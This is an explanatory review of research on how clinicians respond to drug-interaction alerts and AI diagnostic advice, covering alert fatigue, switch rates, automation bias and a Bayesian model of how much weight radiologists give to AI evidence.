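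Newton and colleagues conclude that fatigue is a mental state that override rates and response times cannot measure, and they recommend also asking clinicians about it. Ray and colleagues propose a different concept. A doctor who reads every alert, responds correctly and goes home exhausted is fatigued in Newton's sense but not in Ray's, while one who cheerfully clicks past warnings of danger may be fatigued only in Ray's. Remedies for one problem could make the other worse. For example, a longer, more detailed alert might prevent some mistakes but tire everyone who reads it.

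The interviews contain support for each proposed mechanism. One junior doctor said that after an alert has popped up 20 times in a day you stop paying attention, whether it is "in red or rainbow or purple". If so, changing the colours would reduce habituation only briefly. Several described overload, but alerts were only one source of it, along with others such as pagers, phone calls and WhatsApp messages. One compared constant repetition to the boy who cried wolf. The number of alerts troubled interviewees mainly when the alerts were repetitive or irrelevant, or arrived all at once.

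The doctors interviewed also gave reasons that have little to do with the alerts. New doctors watched colleagues click through warnings and learned to do the same. Some dismissed alerts automatically because a senior doctor had told them to prescribe the drug. Even much better alerts might not change either habit. Interviews cannot show how common these reactions are, or how often the doctors were wrong about an alert they thought they recognised.

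### Severity tiers, pharmacists, required reasons and hard stops

Designers have tried to make alerts more effective by changing how they look, who receives them and how hard they are to dismiss. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, compared such designs across 39 articles. Prescribers accepted 39% of the advice delivered in pop-ups and 62% of the advice delivered in other ways. The only alternative that appeared to raise acceptance was role tailoring, in which the software alerts a pharmacist, who then decides whether to contact the prescriber.

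Hussain and colleagues offer three possible reasons: pharmacists word their warnings more politely than the red capitals of a pop-up, they leave the doctor free to think about the rest of the case, and they filter out irrelevant warnings. The behavior of the doctors in Shanghai is consistent with this. After refusing the software's advice, they usually gave way if a pharmacist also objected.

The evidence for role tailoring is still limited. It comes from four studies, in areas such as antibiotic choice and doses for patients with poor kidney function, where doctors may be more willing to take advice anyway. Filtering also raises the acceptance rate by itself, since the doctor never hears about the alerts that the pharmacist dismisses. It saves the doctor time but moves the work of sorting alerts to the pharmacist, who may also become overloaded.

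The comparison used only the 22 studies that checked patients' charts for later changes, because the counting method makes a large difference. Three studies measured acceptance both ways, and the rates were 26% from clicks in the pop-up and 41% from the chart in the first, 40% and 66% in the second, and 18% and 47% in the third. Doctors often dismissed a warning and corrected the order afterwards. In Seoul, by contrast, the acceptance rate from the log was too high.

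Severity tiers use different colours, wording or required responses for more and less dangerous problems. In one hospital study covered by the *Modulators* review, acceptance rose after the hospital divided its interaction alerts by severity. In another, prescribers became four times as likely to accept an alert, but the hospital had also changed the display, tailoring and timing of its checks, so the gain can't be attributed to the tiers alone. Hussain and colleagues compared systems and saw no clear advantage for tiered pop-ups. Higher acceptance in the top tier is also weak evidence for the design, because clinicians have more reason to accept alerts about more dangerous problems, whatever the design.

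Some systems require prescribers to give a reason before overriding an alert, but this did not appear to raise acceptance in Hussain's comparison either. Some of the Australian junior doctors welcomed the requirement for important alerts because it made them at least skim the text. One judged an alert's importance by how easy it was to close: "if it was so important, you couldn't click x, right?" But British general practitioners said forced responses made it harder to read the advice, because they couldn't look in the patient's notes while the box was open. One, who had to choose from a list of actions such as calling an ambulance but had done none of them, began to wonder whether the software was implying they were a bad doctor.

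A hard stop blocks the clinician from proceeding or makes an override very laborious. Hussain and colleagues left hard stops out of their comparison, but they note that these have sometimes kept patients from receiving potentially life-saving treatment in time. A doctor could have dismissed an ordinary pop-up with the same mistaken advice in one click. Requiring doctors to respond also does not guarantee that they will accept the advice. In one primary care study, doctors accepted more alerts once they had to respond before closing the patient's chart, but acceptance across the whole study was still only 9.5%.

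Showing fewer alerts seems more promising than making each one harder to override. In a randomized trial in nine intensive care units, hospitals limited drug interaction alerts to combinations that experts considered high-risk. Staff then gave patients 12% fewer high-risk combinations, according to *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* from AONL, an American organisation of nursing leaders. The trial counted the drugs patients received, so the decrease cannot result from dividing by fewer alerts, as a change in the override rate could.

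### Whether interaction alerts protect patients

*Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found eight controlled studies published up to the end of 2024, seven of them randomized trials, with 43,413 patients in total. The alerts had a modest effect on prescribing, with the odds of the desired change about twice as high as without alerts (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 4.27). They did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent (odds ratio 0.86, interval 0.56 to 1.34).

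That interval includes both a worthwhile benefit and a moderate harm. Deaths were too rare to settle the question, at 0.14% of patients with alerts and 0.07% without, and the difference could easily be due to chance. After more than three decades of research, the studies do not show that interaction alerts make patients safer, but they do not rule it out either. The finding covers only interaction alerts, so ordering systems may still prevent other errors, such as wrong doses.

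Baysari, Li and colleagues, in *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, studied five Australian hospitals as they moved to electronic records. Two switched on interaction alerts and three did not. Pharmacists reviewed more than 2,000 patient charts from six months before and six months after the change, looking for drug combinations that could interact and noting which were clinically relevant for the patient and which caused harm. The alerts made no significant difference to clinically relevant interactions or to harm.

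Of the 37,229 potential interactions, 200 (0.5%) harmed a patient. Software that warned about every potential interaction would raise about 186 alerts for each one that caused harm, and most of those alerts would be useless even if clinicians read them all carefully. Because harm was so rare, the study could also have missed a small reduction in it.

Young, Baysari and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic medical record-integrated opioid-related drug-drug interaction alerts and associated harm*, examined 1,144 patients who received an opioid at the same hospitals. The alerts cut the odds that a patient had any potential opioid interaction by 45%, but the odds of a clinically relevant one did not change (odds ratio 1.06, interval 0.72 to 1.55). This suggests that doctors changed some prescriptions in response to the alerts rather than simply ignoring them, but mostly where the combination posed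 little danger. Perhaps the riskier combinations, such as an opioid with a sedative, were more often deliberate, and doctors who had already weighed the risk learned nothing from the warning.

Fatigue could explain some overrides, but if alerts are wrong for the patient or tell the doctor nothing new, a fully attentive doctor would override about as many. Few hospitals have been willing to help find out. Baysari told Australian Pharmacist (*Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?*) that the team struggled to find hospitals that would leave their interaction alerts off, because everyone assumed the alerts were working.

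## How often clinicians change a decision when a computer contradicts it

Researchers often can't tell whether a doctor who overrides a drug alert disagreed with it. They can avoid this problem by asking clinicians for a diagnosis, showing them a computer's answer and then asking again. In such experiments, clinicians have adopted the computer's answer in 11% to 79% of disagreements.

### Switching to a right answer and to a wrong one

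The melanoma counts earlier showed that clinicians can use advice well or badly at the same overall switch rate, so it helps to calculate two rates instead. The helpful switch rate is how often clinicians switch when they were wrong and the system was right, and the harmful switch rate is how often they switch when they were right and the system was wrong. The gap between the two rates shows how well clinicians can tell good advice from bad. If the rates are equal, clinicians are switching without regard to whether the advice is correct.

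Clinicians may benefit from advice even if they cannot tell good advice from bad. Suppose a doctor and a program disagree about 100 patients, and the program is right about 70 of them. If the doctor adopts the program's answer in 50 of these cases, chosen at random, that corrects 35 mistakes and creates 15 on average, a net gain of 20. If the doctor chooses the 50 cases better, correcting 45 mistakes and creating 5, the net gain is 40.

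When there are only two possible answers, such as melanoma or mole, one side of any disagreement must be right. If the program is right in a share *p* of disagreements, and clinicians switch to its answer at rate *h* when it is right and *w* when it is wrong, the net gain per disagreement is *ph* − (1 − *p*)*w*. An increase in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that clinicians judged the advice well, since even following the program blindly improves accuracy if it is right in most disagreements.

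*Do physicians value decision support?* (Dreiseitl and Binder, 2005) describes an early experiment in which 52 dermatologists rated 25 images of skin lesions and decided whether to remove each one. They then saw a program's recommendations and could revise their answers. They changed their diagnosis in 24% of the cases where the program disagreed with them. They were less likely to follow the program when they had been confident in their first answer, and more experienced dermatologists changed their diagnosis slightly less often.

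Dreiseitl and Binder found that dermatologists changed their answer 24% of the time when a program disagreed with them, and concluded that physicians are "quite susceptible" to such advice. The same result could also be read as stubbornness, since the dermatologists kept their own answer the other 76% of the time. The 24% figure can't show which reading is right, because it doesn't measure how often the program was correct when they disagreed.

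The 2020 web survey *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* reports responses to correct and incorrect advice separately. Twelve dermatologists at German university hospitals each classified 100 images as melanoma or mole, and later saw the same images with their earlier answer, the program's answer and its confidence. They switched to the program's answer in 43% of disagreements. They switched 46% of the time when the program was right and 39% when it was wrong, but with so few dermatologists the seven-point gap could easily be due to chance.

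The dermatologists' accuracy still rose from 65.0% to 73.6%, mainly because the program was usually right when they disagreed. The program was right and the dermatologist wrong on 27% of the images, and the reverse was true on 10%. If the dermatologists had switched to the program's answer at random in 43% of disagreements, their accuracy would have risen by about 7 points, close to their actual gain of 8.6.

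The dermatologists could have done better by giving more weight to the program's stated confidence, which averaged 65% when the program was right and the dermatologist was wrong, and 33% when the program was wrong and the dermatologist was right. They switched to the program's answer more often when its stated confidence was higher, but they still gave up many correct answers.

On average, the dermatologists' confidence rose from 67% to 79% when the program agreed with them and fell from 62% to 44% when it disagreed. Confidence rose even when both were wrong, from 62% to 70%, and fell from 63% to 48% when only the dermatologist was right.

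These results come from older systems. The program in the 2020 survey could only distinguish melanomas from moles and gave a percentage rather than reasons. All 12 dermatologists were co-authors of the study, so they may have taken more care than a typical user.

### From one disagreement in ten to four in five

More recent experiments have produced both much lower and much higher switch rates. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Küper, Lodde and colleagues asked 223 dermatologists to judge 24 skin lesions on a sliding scale from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign". After each judgment, they saw the system's advice on the same scale and could move their slider. The researchers told them the system was 80% accurate, and set its advice to be wrong for 5 of the 24 images.

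The dermatologists rarely changed their answers when the system disagreed with them. When they were wrong and the advice was right, they corrected their answer in 139 of 1,384 cases, or 10%. When they were right and the advice was wrong, they gave up their answer in 82 of 569 cases, or 14%. Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point, whereas adopting the system's answer in every disagreement would have raised it by about 15 points.

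The scoring probably explains why these dermatologists' harmful switch rate was higher than their helpful one, which makes them look worse than chance at recognising good advice. Küper and colleagues counted any answer near the middle of the scale, from 41 to 60, as wrong. If a dermatologist had placed a melanoma at 70 and lowered the slider to 55 after wrong advice, this counted as a switch to a wrong answer. If a dermatologist had placed it at 30 and raised the slider to 55 after correct advice, this did not count as a correction. Measured by how far they moved the slider toward the advice, the dermatologists gave correct advice slightly more weight than wrong advice.

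By contrast, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, found that clinicians usually switched to the program's answer when it contradicted theirs. Three professors and ten residents at a hospital in Seoul diagnosed ear disease from 100 images, first alone and three months later with a program's answers. Their original diagnosis differed from the program's in 499 cases, and they accepted the program's answer in 395 (79%) of them. The final diagnosis was correct in 96% of the cases where they accepted the program's answer and 32% where they rejected it.

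The published counts imply that when the program correctly contradicted a wrong diagnosis, clinicians switched to the right one about 85% of the time. When it contradicted a correct diagnosis, they gave that diagnosis up about 30% of the time. However, the program was wrong on only five images, so the 30% figure could be quite different with another five.

| Study | All disagreements | Clinician wrong, system right | Clinician right, system wrong |
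|---|---|---|---|
| Dreiseitl and Binder | 24% | | |
| *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy* | 43% | 46% | 39% |
| Melanoma counts by Wies and colleagues | 52% | 55% | 44% |
| Küper and colleagues | 11% | 10% | 14% |
| Yi and colleagues | 79% | about 85% | about 30% |

The studies' results probably differ partly because the systems outperformed the people they advised by different amounts. The ear program was right on 95% of the images, while junior residents working alone were right on 54% and senior residents on 65%. The dermatologists in the slider experiment were right about 64% of the time and were told that the system was right 80% of the time. They had less to gain from deferring than the residents did, though they could still have gained far more than they did.

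The time between the two answers may also matter. A dermatologist who moved the slider was revising a judgment made moments earlier. The ear clinicians had given their first answers three months before and had probably forgotten most of them, so they could accept the program's diagnosis without feeling they had changed their minds. A long gap also adds random changes. The ear clinicians replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one 33 times even though the program's diagnosis was also correct, which Yi and colleagues attributed to ordinary variation between readings.

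Clinicians also fail to follow correct advice when they examine something more complicated than a photograph. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors looked for signs of cancer in Barrett's esophagus, a condition in which the lining of the gullet changes. A correct suggestion led them to fix a mistake in 8% of all assessments, but in 16% their final diagnosis was wrong even though the suggestion was correct.

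### How much harm wrong advice does

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which covered how to evaluate its answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. The other half received the original recommendations.

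Physicians who received the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations had been altered to include errors. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1% with the altered ones. They did not have to look at the advice, but about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician.

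These averages include three cases in which both groups received the same advice. If the planted errors affected only the other three, physicians who saw the errors diagnosed about 62% of those cases correctly, compared with about 90% in the group without errors. That is a large drop, but physicians reached the right diagnosis in most of those cases despite the bad advice.

The trial had no group that worked without advice, so the difference combines two effects. Some physicians may have followed a planted error and given up a diagnosis they would otherwise have reached. Others may have been unable to make the diagnosis alone and missed out on the help that the control group received. Only the first effect is automation bias, the tendency to give a computer's advice more weight than it deserves. The trial also cannot show whether the training reduced this bias, because every participant had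 taken the course.

Comparing with unaided doctors can greatly change the conclusion about how much a computer sways doctors, because they may reach the same wrong diagnosis on their own. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only about half. When the main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 56% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 39% of the time if it was hidden.

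Without the hidden suggestions for comparison, the assistant would have seemed to mislead doctors in more than half of these cases. Most of the matches would probably have occurred anyway, because symptoms that point to the wrong disease can mislead both doctors and software. The assistant may account for the remaining 17 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant. Overall, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three more often when they could see the suggestions (75% compared with 62%).

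Clinicians may also accept advice they have doubts about. In the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, most of whom were nurses, trusted incorrect recommendations less on average than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The study suggests that clinicians may accept a recommendation because it seems plausible, saves effort or is hard to check.

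### When the contradicting evidence comes from patients

In the experiments above, clinicians weighed the computer's answer against their own judgment of a single case. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians could discover from a series of patients that an AI system was wrong. They told 105 physicians that an AI had classified patients with an invented disease as either highly sensitive or not very sensitive to a new drug. The physicians then saw 60 patients, 30 with each label. They decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient recovered before seeing the next.

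The labels were meaningless, since 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered whatever their label. Physicians nevertheless gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

Each physician left about ten more patients untreated in the group with the unfavourable label than in the other group. Because the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, this meant about five fewer recoveries among that group's 30 patients.

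In a second experiment with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the supposedly sensitive patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct rating was zero for both.

Part of the problem is that physicians who follow a wrong label see little evidence against it. To learn whether a drug works, they have to see what happens to similar patients who do not take it. In the first experiment, the typical physician left only about three of the 30 supposedly sensitive patients untreated, too few to estimate how many would recover without the drug. Physicians who believed the label could have discovered the error by experimenting more.

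The experiments are weaker evidence about AI in particular, because Vinas and colleagues did not include a group of physicians who saw no labels, or who saw labels from a human expert. They had previously found the same pattern among members of the public without describing the labels as AI-generated, so people may put too much faith in labels from any source. The physicians also knew nothing about the patients except the label, and had no reason to think that the system was untested. A doctor with a full medical history and some knowledge of the drug would have more reason to doubt the labels.

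Because the physicians saw the label before making any decision, this kind of error would not show up in a switch rate.

### Whether experience protects clinicians

Experienced clinicians generally resist wrong advice better than novices. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

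The largest recent comparison is *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 under a different title. It included 153 primary care physicians, 320 medical students and 623 members of the public. The physicians and students typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin images, while the public had the easier task of telling melanomas from moles. Some participants saw only the program's prediction and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as similar images or a paragraph by a language model.

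The program's advice raised the share of cases in which the physicians' top diagnosis was correct from 11.5% to 33%. When the program was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy among members of the public fell by about 15 percentage points if the prediction came without an explanation and by 21 points if a language model explained it. Xu told Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, whereas non-experts may use its explanation to form an opinion.

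These figures are weaker evidence for that than they seem, though it may still be true. The physicians were right only 11.5% of the time without help, so even if they had followed every piece of wrong advice, their accuracy could not have fallen by much more than 11 points on images of similar difficulty. Members of the public started at about 70%, so their accuracy could have fallen much further.

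The students are a better comparison because they did the same task as the physicians. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that students deferred noticeably more to incorrect advice than experienced doctors did. This finding is based on the share of participants whose final answers were right only when the program was right, which was about seven percentage points higher among students after adjustment.

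This measure does not separate deference from ignorance. Each participant saw only two or three images with wrong advice, and a student who ignored the program but could not identify those conditions would count as deferential. Some of the difference between students and physicians may therefore come from their knowledge of skin disease. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants had performed worse before they saw any advice.

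Professors in the ear study rejected 34% of the program's contradicting answers, compared with 20% for junior residents. When professors rejected an answer, their final diagnosis was right 42% of the time, compared with 17% for junior residents. So the professors had better reasons to reject advice, but they still rejected it too often, since they were wrong in more than half of those cases.

Experience also seems to make people less willing to take advice in general. In the slider experiment, dermatologists with more experience gave slightly less weight to the system, so they avoided some wrong advice but also missed some good advice. The advice raised accuracy by about one point both for dermatologists with up to five years' experience and for their more experienced colleagues.

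### Confidence and deciding first

Confidence has a similar double effect, so it only helps if people are more confident when they are right. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that more self-confident people were less likely to follow incorrect advice. But Dreiseitl and Binder found that confident dermatologists were less likely to follow the program in general.

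In the 2020 melanoma survey, dermatologists were only slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Before they saw any advice, their confidence averaged 67% for correct answers and 61% for incorrect ones. A dermatologist who switched only when unsure would have kept many wrong answers and given up many correct ones.

In the experiment by Küper and colleagues, dermatologists who trusted the system more were more likely to accept its advice, whether it was correct or wrong. Raising trust in general would therefore do little to help doctors tell correct advice from wrong advice.

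Doctors can change an answer they have already committed to, though they may be reluctant. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 American physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain. They answered four questions about the patient's care, and after each answer they could consult GPT-4 and revise. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white man play the patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman.

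The physicians had a lot of room to improve, since only 12% initially chose the correct response to the patient's symptoms, a full dose of aspirin and referral to the emergency department. The study used a single case. It also had no group that reconsidered its answers without GPT-4, so some of the gain may have come from taking a second look. Average scores also can't show how often physicians gave up a correct answer. Still, these physicians were willing to change decisions they had just made.

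Seeing the advice first may make clinicians more deferential. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see the program's answer either before or after making their own diagnosis. Among physicians who received explanations from a language model, the share who were right only when the program was right was 19 percentage points higher in the group that saw the program's answer first. But final accuracy was about the same in both orders, as it was in the American trial by Everett and colleagues. Deferring more often to a program that is usually right can prevent about as many errors as it causes.

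This partly explains why the studies' results differ. Specialists who had just committed to a judgment about an image switched least often. The physicians who were misled by the invented labels had made no judgment of their own and had no medical knowledge that could help them. In the Pakistani trial, physicians could read a recommendation while still working out the diagnosis. The experiments also differ in the clinicians' expertise, the accuracy of the advice and how it was presented, so they cannot show how much any one factor contributed to the difference in results.

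### Evidence from a working clinic

Few studies have tracked clinicians' disagreements with AI in ordinary care. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined 461 visits to an online urgent care clinic run by Cedars-Sinai, a health system in Los Angeles. Before each visit, patients answered questions in a structured chat. If the AI's confidence was high enough, it then made recommendations that the physician could read, covering diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals.

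The treating physician's final recommendations matched the AI's in 56.8% of visits. Other physicians then rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of visits and the treating physician's in 67.1%. The AI's recommendations were rated higher in 20.8% of visits, the treating physician's in 11.3%, and the two were rated equally in the rest. If matching recommendations always received equal ratings, the AI's were rated higher in about half of the disagreements and the physician's in about a quarter.

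This suggests that physicians could have improved care by following the AI more often, but it does not show that they rejected its advice. Zeltzer and colleagues did not know whether the physicians had looked at the AI's recommendations or what they would have decided without them. The cases counted as disagreement could therefore include physicians who never opened the recommendations, and those counted as agreement could include physicians who changed a decision after reading them.

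The reviewers also knew which recommendations came from the AI, and this could have influenced their scores in either direction. The AI made its recommendations before the consultation, whereas the physician could ask further questions and hear new details. Zeltzer and colleagues found that the AI was better at spotting warning signs and following guidelines, but physicians were better at adapting to information that changed during the visit. In some of these disagreements, the AI's advice may have been reasonable when given but out of date by the time the physician made a decision.

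## How much weight clinicians give to a computer's evidence

A switch rate records only whether a clinician's final answer changed. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, sees a program's result that strongly suggests pneumonia, and raises the estimate to 45%. If the radiologist answers "yes" only above 50%, the answer is still no, and a researcher who counts switches would conclude that the program had no effect. A move from 49% to 51% would count as a switch, although the program barely influenced the radiologist. To measure how much weight clinicians give to a computer's evidence, researchers have to ask for probabilities before and after clinicians see it, and compare the change with how much the evidence justified.

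### Odds and likelihood ratios

This comparison is easier to make with odds than with percentages. The odds of a disease are the chance that the patient has it divided by the chance that the patient does not. A 20% chance is odds of 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, or 1 to 4, and a 50% chance is odds of 1. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a chance, so odds of 0.25 give 0.25 / 1.25 = 20%.

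The strength of a test result as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how often the result occurs in patients with the disease divided by how often it occurs in patients without it. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) asked Danish family doctors to interpret a test that is positive in 80% of patients with a urinary infection and 40% of patients without one. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2. A negative result occurs in 20% of infected patients and 60% of the others, so its likelihood ratio is one-third.

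Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability, multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio. If the patient's chance of infection was 20%, a positive result on this test doubles the odds from 0.25 to 0.5, which raises the chance to 33%. A negative result divides the odds by three, which lowers the chance to about 8%. The negative result is stronger evidence because it changes the odds by a larger factor.

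A doctor can multiply the odds of disease by the likelihood ratios of two pieces of evidence only if the two are independent. Independence here means that one result does not help predict the other, either among patients who have the disease or among those who do not. If a doctor's reading and a program's reading are both based on the same shadow on an X-ray, multiplying by both ratios counts the shadow twice.

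### The updating formula

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured the weight that radiologists give to a program with a formula based on work by the economist David Grether:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from the clinician's own reading)

Logarithms turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so each source can have its own weight. Without logarithms, the final odds are the AI's likelihood ratio raised to the power *b*, multiplied by the clinician's own odds raised to the power *d*. If *b* and *d* are both 1, and the likelihood ratio takes into account what the clinician already knows, the formula is Bayes' rule. If *b* is 0, the clinician ignores the AI. If *b* is 0.5, the clinician treats a likelihood ratio of 9 as if it were 3.

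Agarwal and colleagues define automation neglect as *b* below *d*, so the clinician gives the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own. Automation bias is the reverse, *b* above *d*. Because these definitions are relative, a clinician with *b* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.4 shows automation bias even though both weights are too low. A clinician whose weights are equal but below 1 favours neither source, but their probability estimate is too close to 50%.

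A clinician can also use the wrong likelihood ratio. The correct one measures what the AI's result adds to what the clinician has already seen. Agarwal and colleagues use the term "signal dependence neglect" for treating the two sources as independent when they are not. Some other researchers call a version of this "correlation neglect".

### The experiment with radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and used 324 past cases from Stanford's health system. The radiologists saw each chest X-ray either by itself or with the program's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the program used.

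For each possible finding, the radiologists used a slider to estimate the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Beforehand, they saw 50 example images with the program's predictions and had to answer questions about how it worked. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the central chest.

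To estimate the weights, the researchers needed the same radiologist's judgment of the same patient with and without the AI. One group of 33 radiologists assessed 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between assessments of the same patient. Another 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI's predictions and then with them. The remaining 159 saw each patient only once, so the researchers used their assessments to compare accuracy but not to estimate *b* and *d*.

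The correct answer was the consensus of five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital. The program ranked patients more accurately than 78% of participants did. An ideal combination of the program's prediction and a typical participant's reading would have outperformed 86% of participants, so using both could have been more accurate than using either alone.

Seeing the program's predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the program's by 18%. But the radiologists' probabilities were no closer to the experts' answers on average, and the radiologists took about 4% longer per patient. Clinical history, by contrast, brought their probabilities 4% closer to the experts' answers.

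The program's predictions produced no average gain because their benefits and harms cancelled out. They helped when the program was confident that a finding was absent, and did harm when it was uncertain, with predictions in the middle of the range. They also helped radiologists who were unsure on their own, but reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that a finding was absent. About 48% of the radiologists improved with the program.

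The version of the formula that fitted best had *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, and assumed that radiologists treat the program's evidence as independent of their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues found that two versions in which radiologists allowed for the overlap between the program's evidence and their own fitted clearly worse. They also considered whether fear of liability might make radiologists raise their probabilities after a worrying prediction but never lower them after a reassuring one. The data did not fit that explanation, because radiologists did lower their probabilities when the program was confident that a finding was absent.

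### A worked case

Suppose a doctor's own reading puts the chance of disease at 20%, and a program produces independent evidence of 10 to 1 in favour of disease. A 20% chance is odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 10, as Bayes' rule requires, gives odds of 2.5, or a chance of 71%.

With the estimated weights, the program's evidence counts as 10 to the power 0.26, or about 1.8, and the doctor's own odds become 0.25 to the power 0.88, or about 0.30. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.54, or a chance of 35%. The doctor has moved 15 percentage points towards the program but should have moved 51. A doctor who diagnoses disease only above 50% would still not diagnose it.

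A doctor who followed Bayes' rule would cross 50%, and so change that answer, with any evidence stronger than 4 to 1. A doctor with the estimated weights would need evidence stronger than about 109 to 1.

The outcome also depends on what the doctor has to decide. Agarwal and colleagues estimated from the participants' recommendations that the median radiologist considered a false alarm half as bad as a missed finding. Such a radiologist would recommend follow-up whenever the chance of a finding exceeded one-third, so 35% would be just enough. A doctor who underweights the computer's evidence can therefore leave the diagnosis unchanged but still recommend another test.

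### Why neglecting overlap can do harm

Giving too little weight to a program's evidence wastes some of its value, but does not by itself make the doctor worse off. Suppose the doctor gives their own reading full weight (*d* = 1), uses the correct likelihood ratio, and sets *b* between 0 and 1. The doctor then moves in the right direction but not far enough. If this smaller move is enough to change the decision, the full move would have changed it too. Every change of decision is therefore correct by Bayes' rule, and the doctor's only error is sometimes keeping a decision that should have changed.

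This guarantee holds only if *d* is 1. A doctor with *d* = 0.88 drifts slightly towards 50%, so one who started at 32% would end up at 34% after seeing an uninformative prediction. If the cutoff for follow-up is one-third, the doctor would order a test despite having learned nothing from the prediction. This effect is too small to explain why uncertain predictions did harm in the experiment, and versions of the formula without neglect of overlap could not reproduce that harm.

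For an example of neglected overlap, suppose that 15% of patients have a certain disease, and that a well-calibrated program puts one patient's chance at 35% because of a faint shadow. Relative to the 15% base rate, the program's result is evidence of about 3 to 1 in favour of disease. A radiologist has seen the same shadow, but also knows that the patient's history makes the disease less likely, and puts the chance at 20%. That estimate already takes the shadow into account, so the program's result adds nothing and the radiologist should stay at 20%.

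A radiologist who treats the result as fresh evidence and gives it full weight would instead go up to 43% and, with a cutoff of one-third, order unnecessary follow-up. With the estimated weights of 0.26 and 0.88, the radiologist would reach only 28% and would not order follow-up. Here, underweighting the program reduces the error from counting the shadow twice.

Clinicians who ignore the overlap between the program's evidence and their own can even change their estimates in the wrong direction. When the program's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists in the experiment raised their probabilities on average, though combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues divided the readings into three groups by how the program's evidence would look to someone who ignored the overlap.

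| If the radiologist ignores the overlap, the program's evidence | Share of readings | Effect of AI on distance from the experts' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Points the right way and does not look too strong | 25.1% | 9.5 points closer |
| Points the right way but looks too strong | 52.4% | 3.2 points further away |
| Points the wrong way | 22.5% | 4.2 points further away |

These changes almost cancel out when weighted by their shares, so the average effect was close to zero. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital would do better to give most cases to either the program or an unaided radiologist than to a radiologist who sees the program's predictions.

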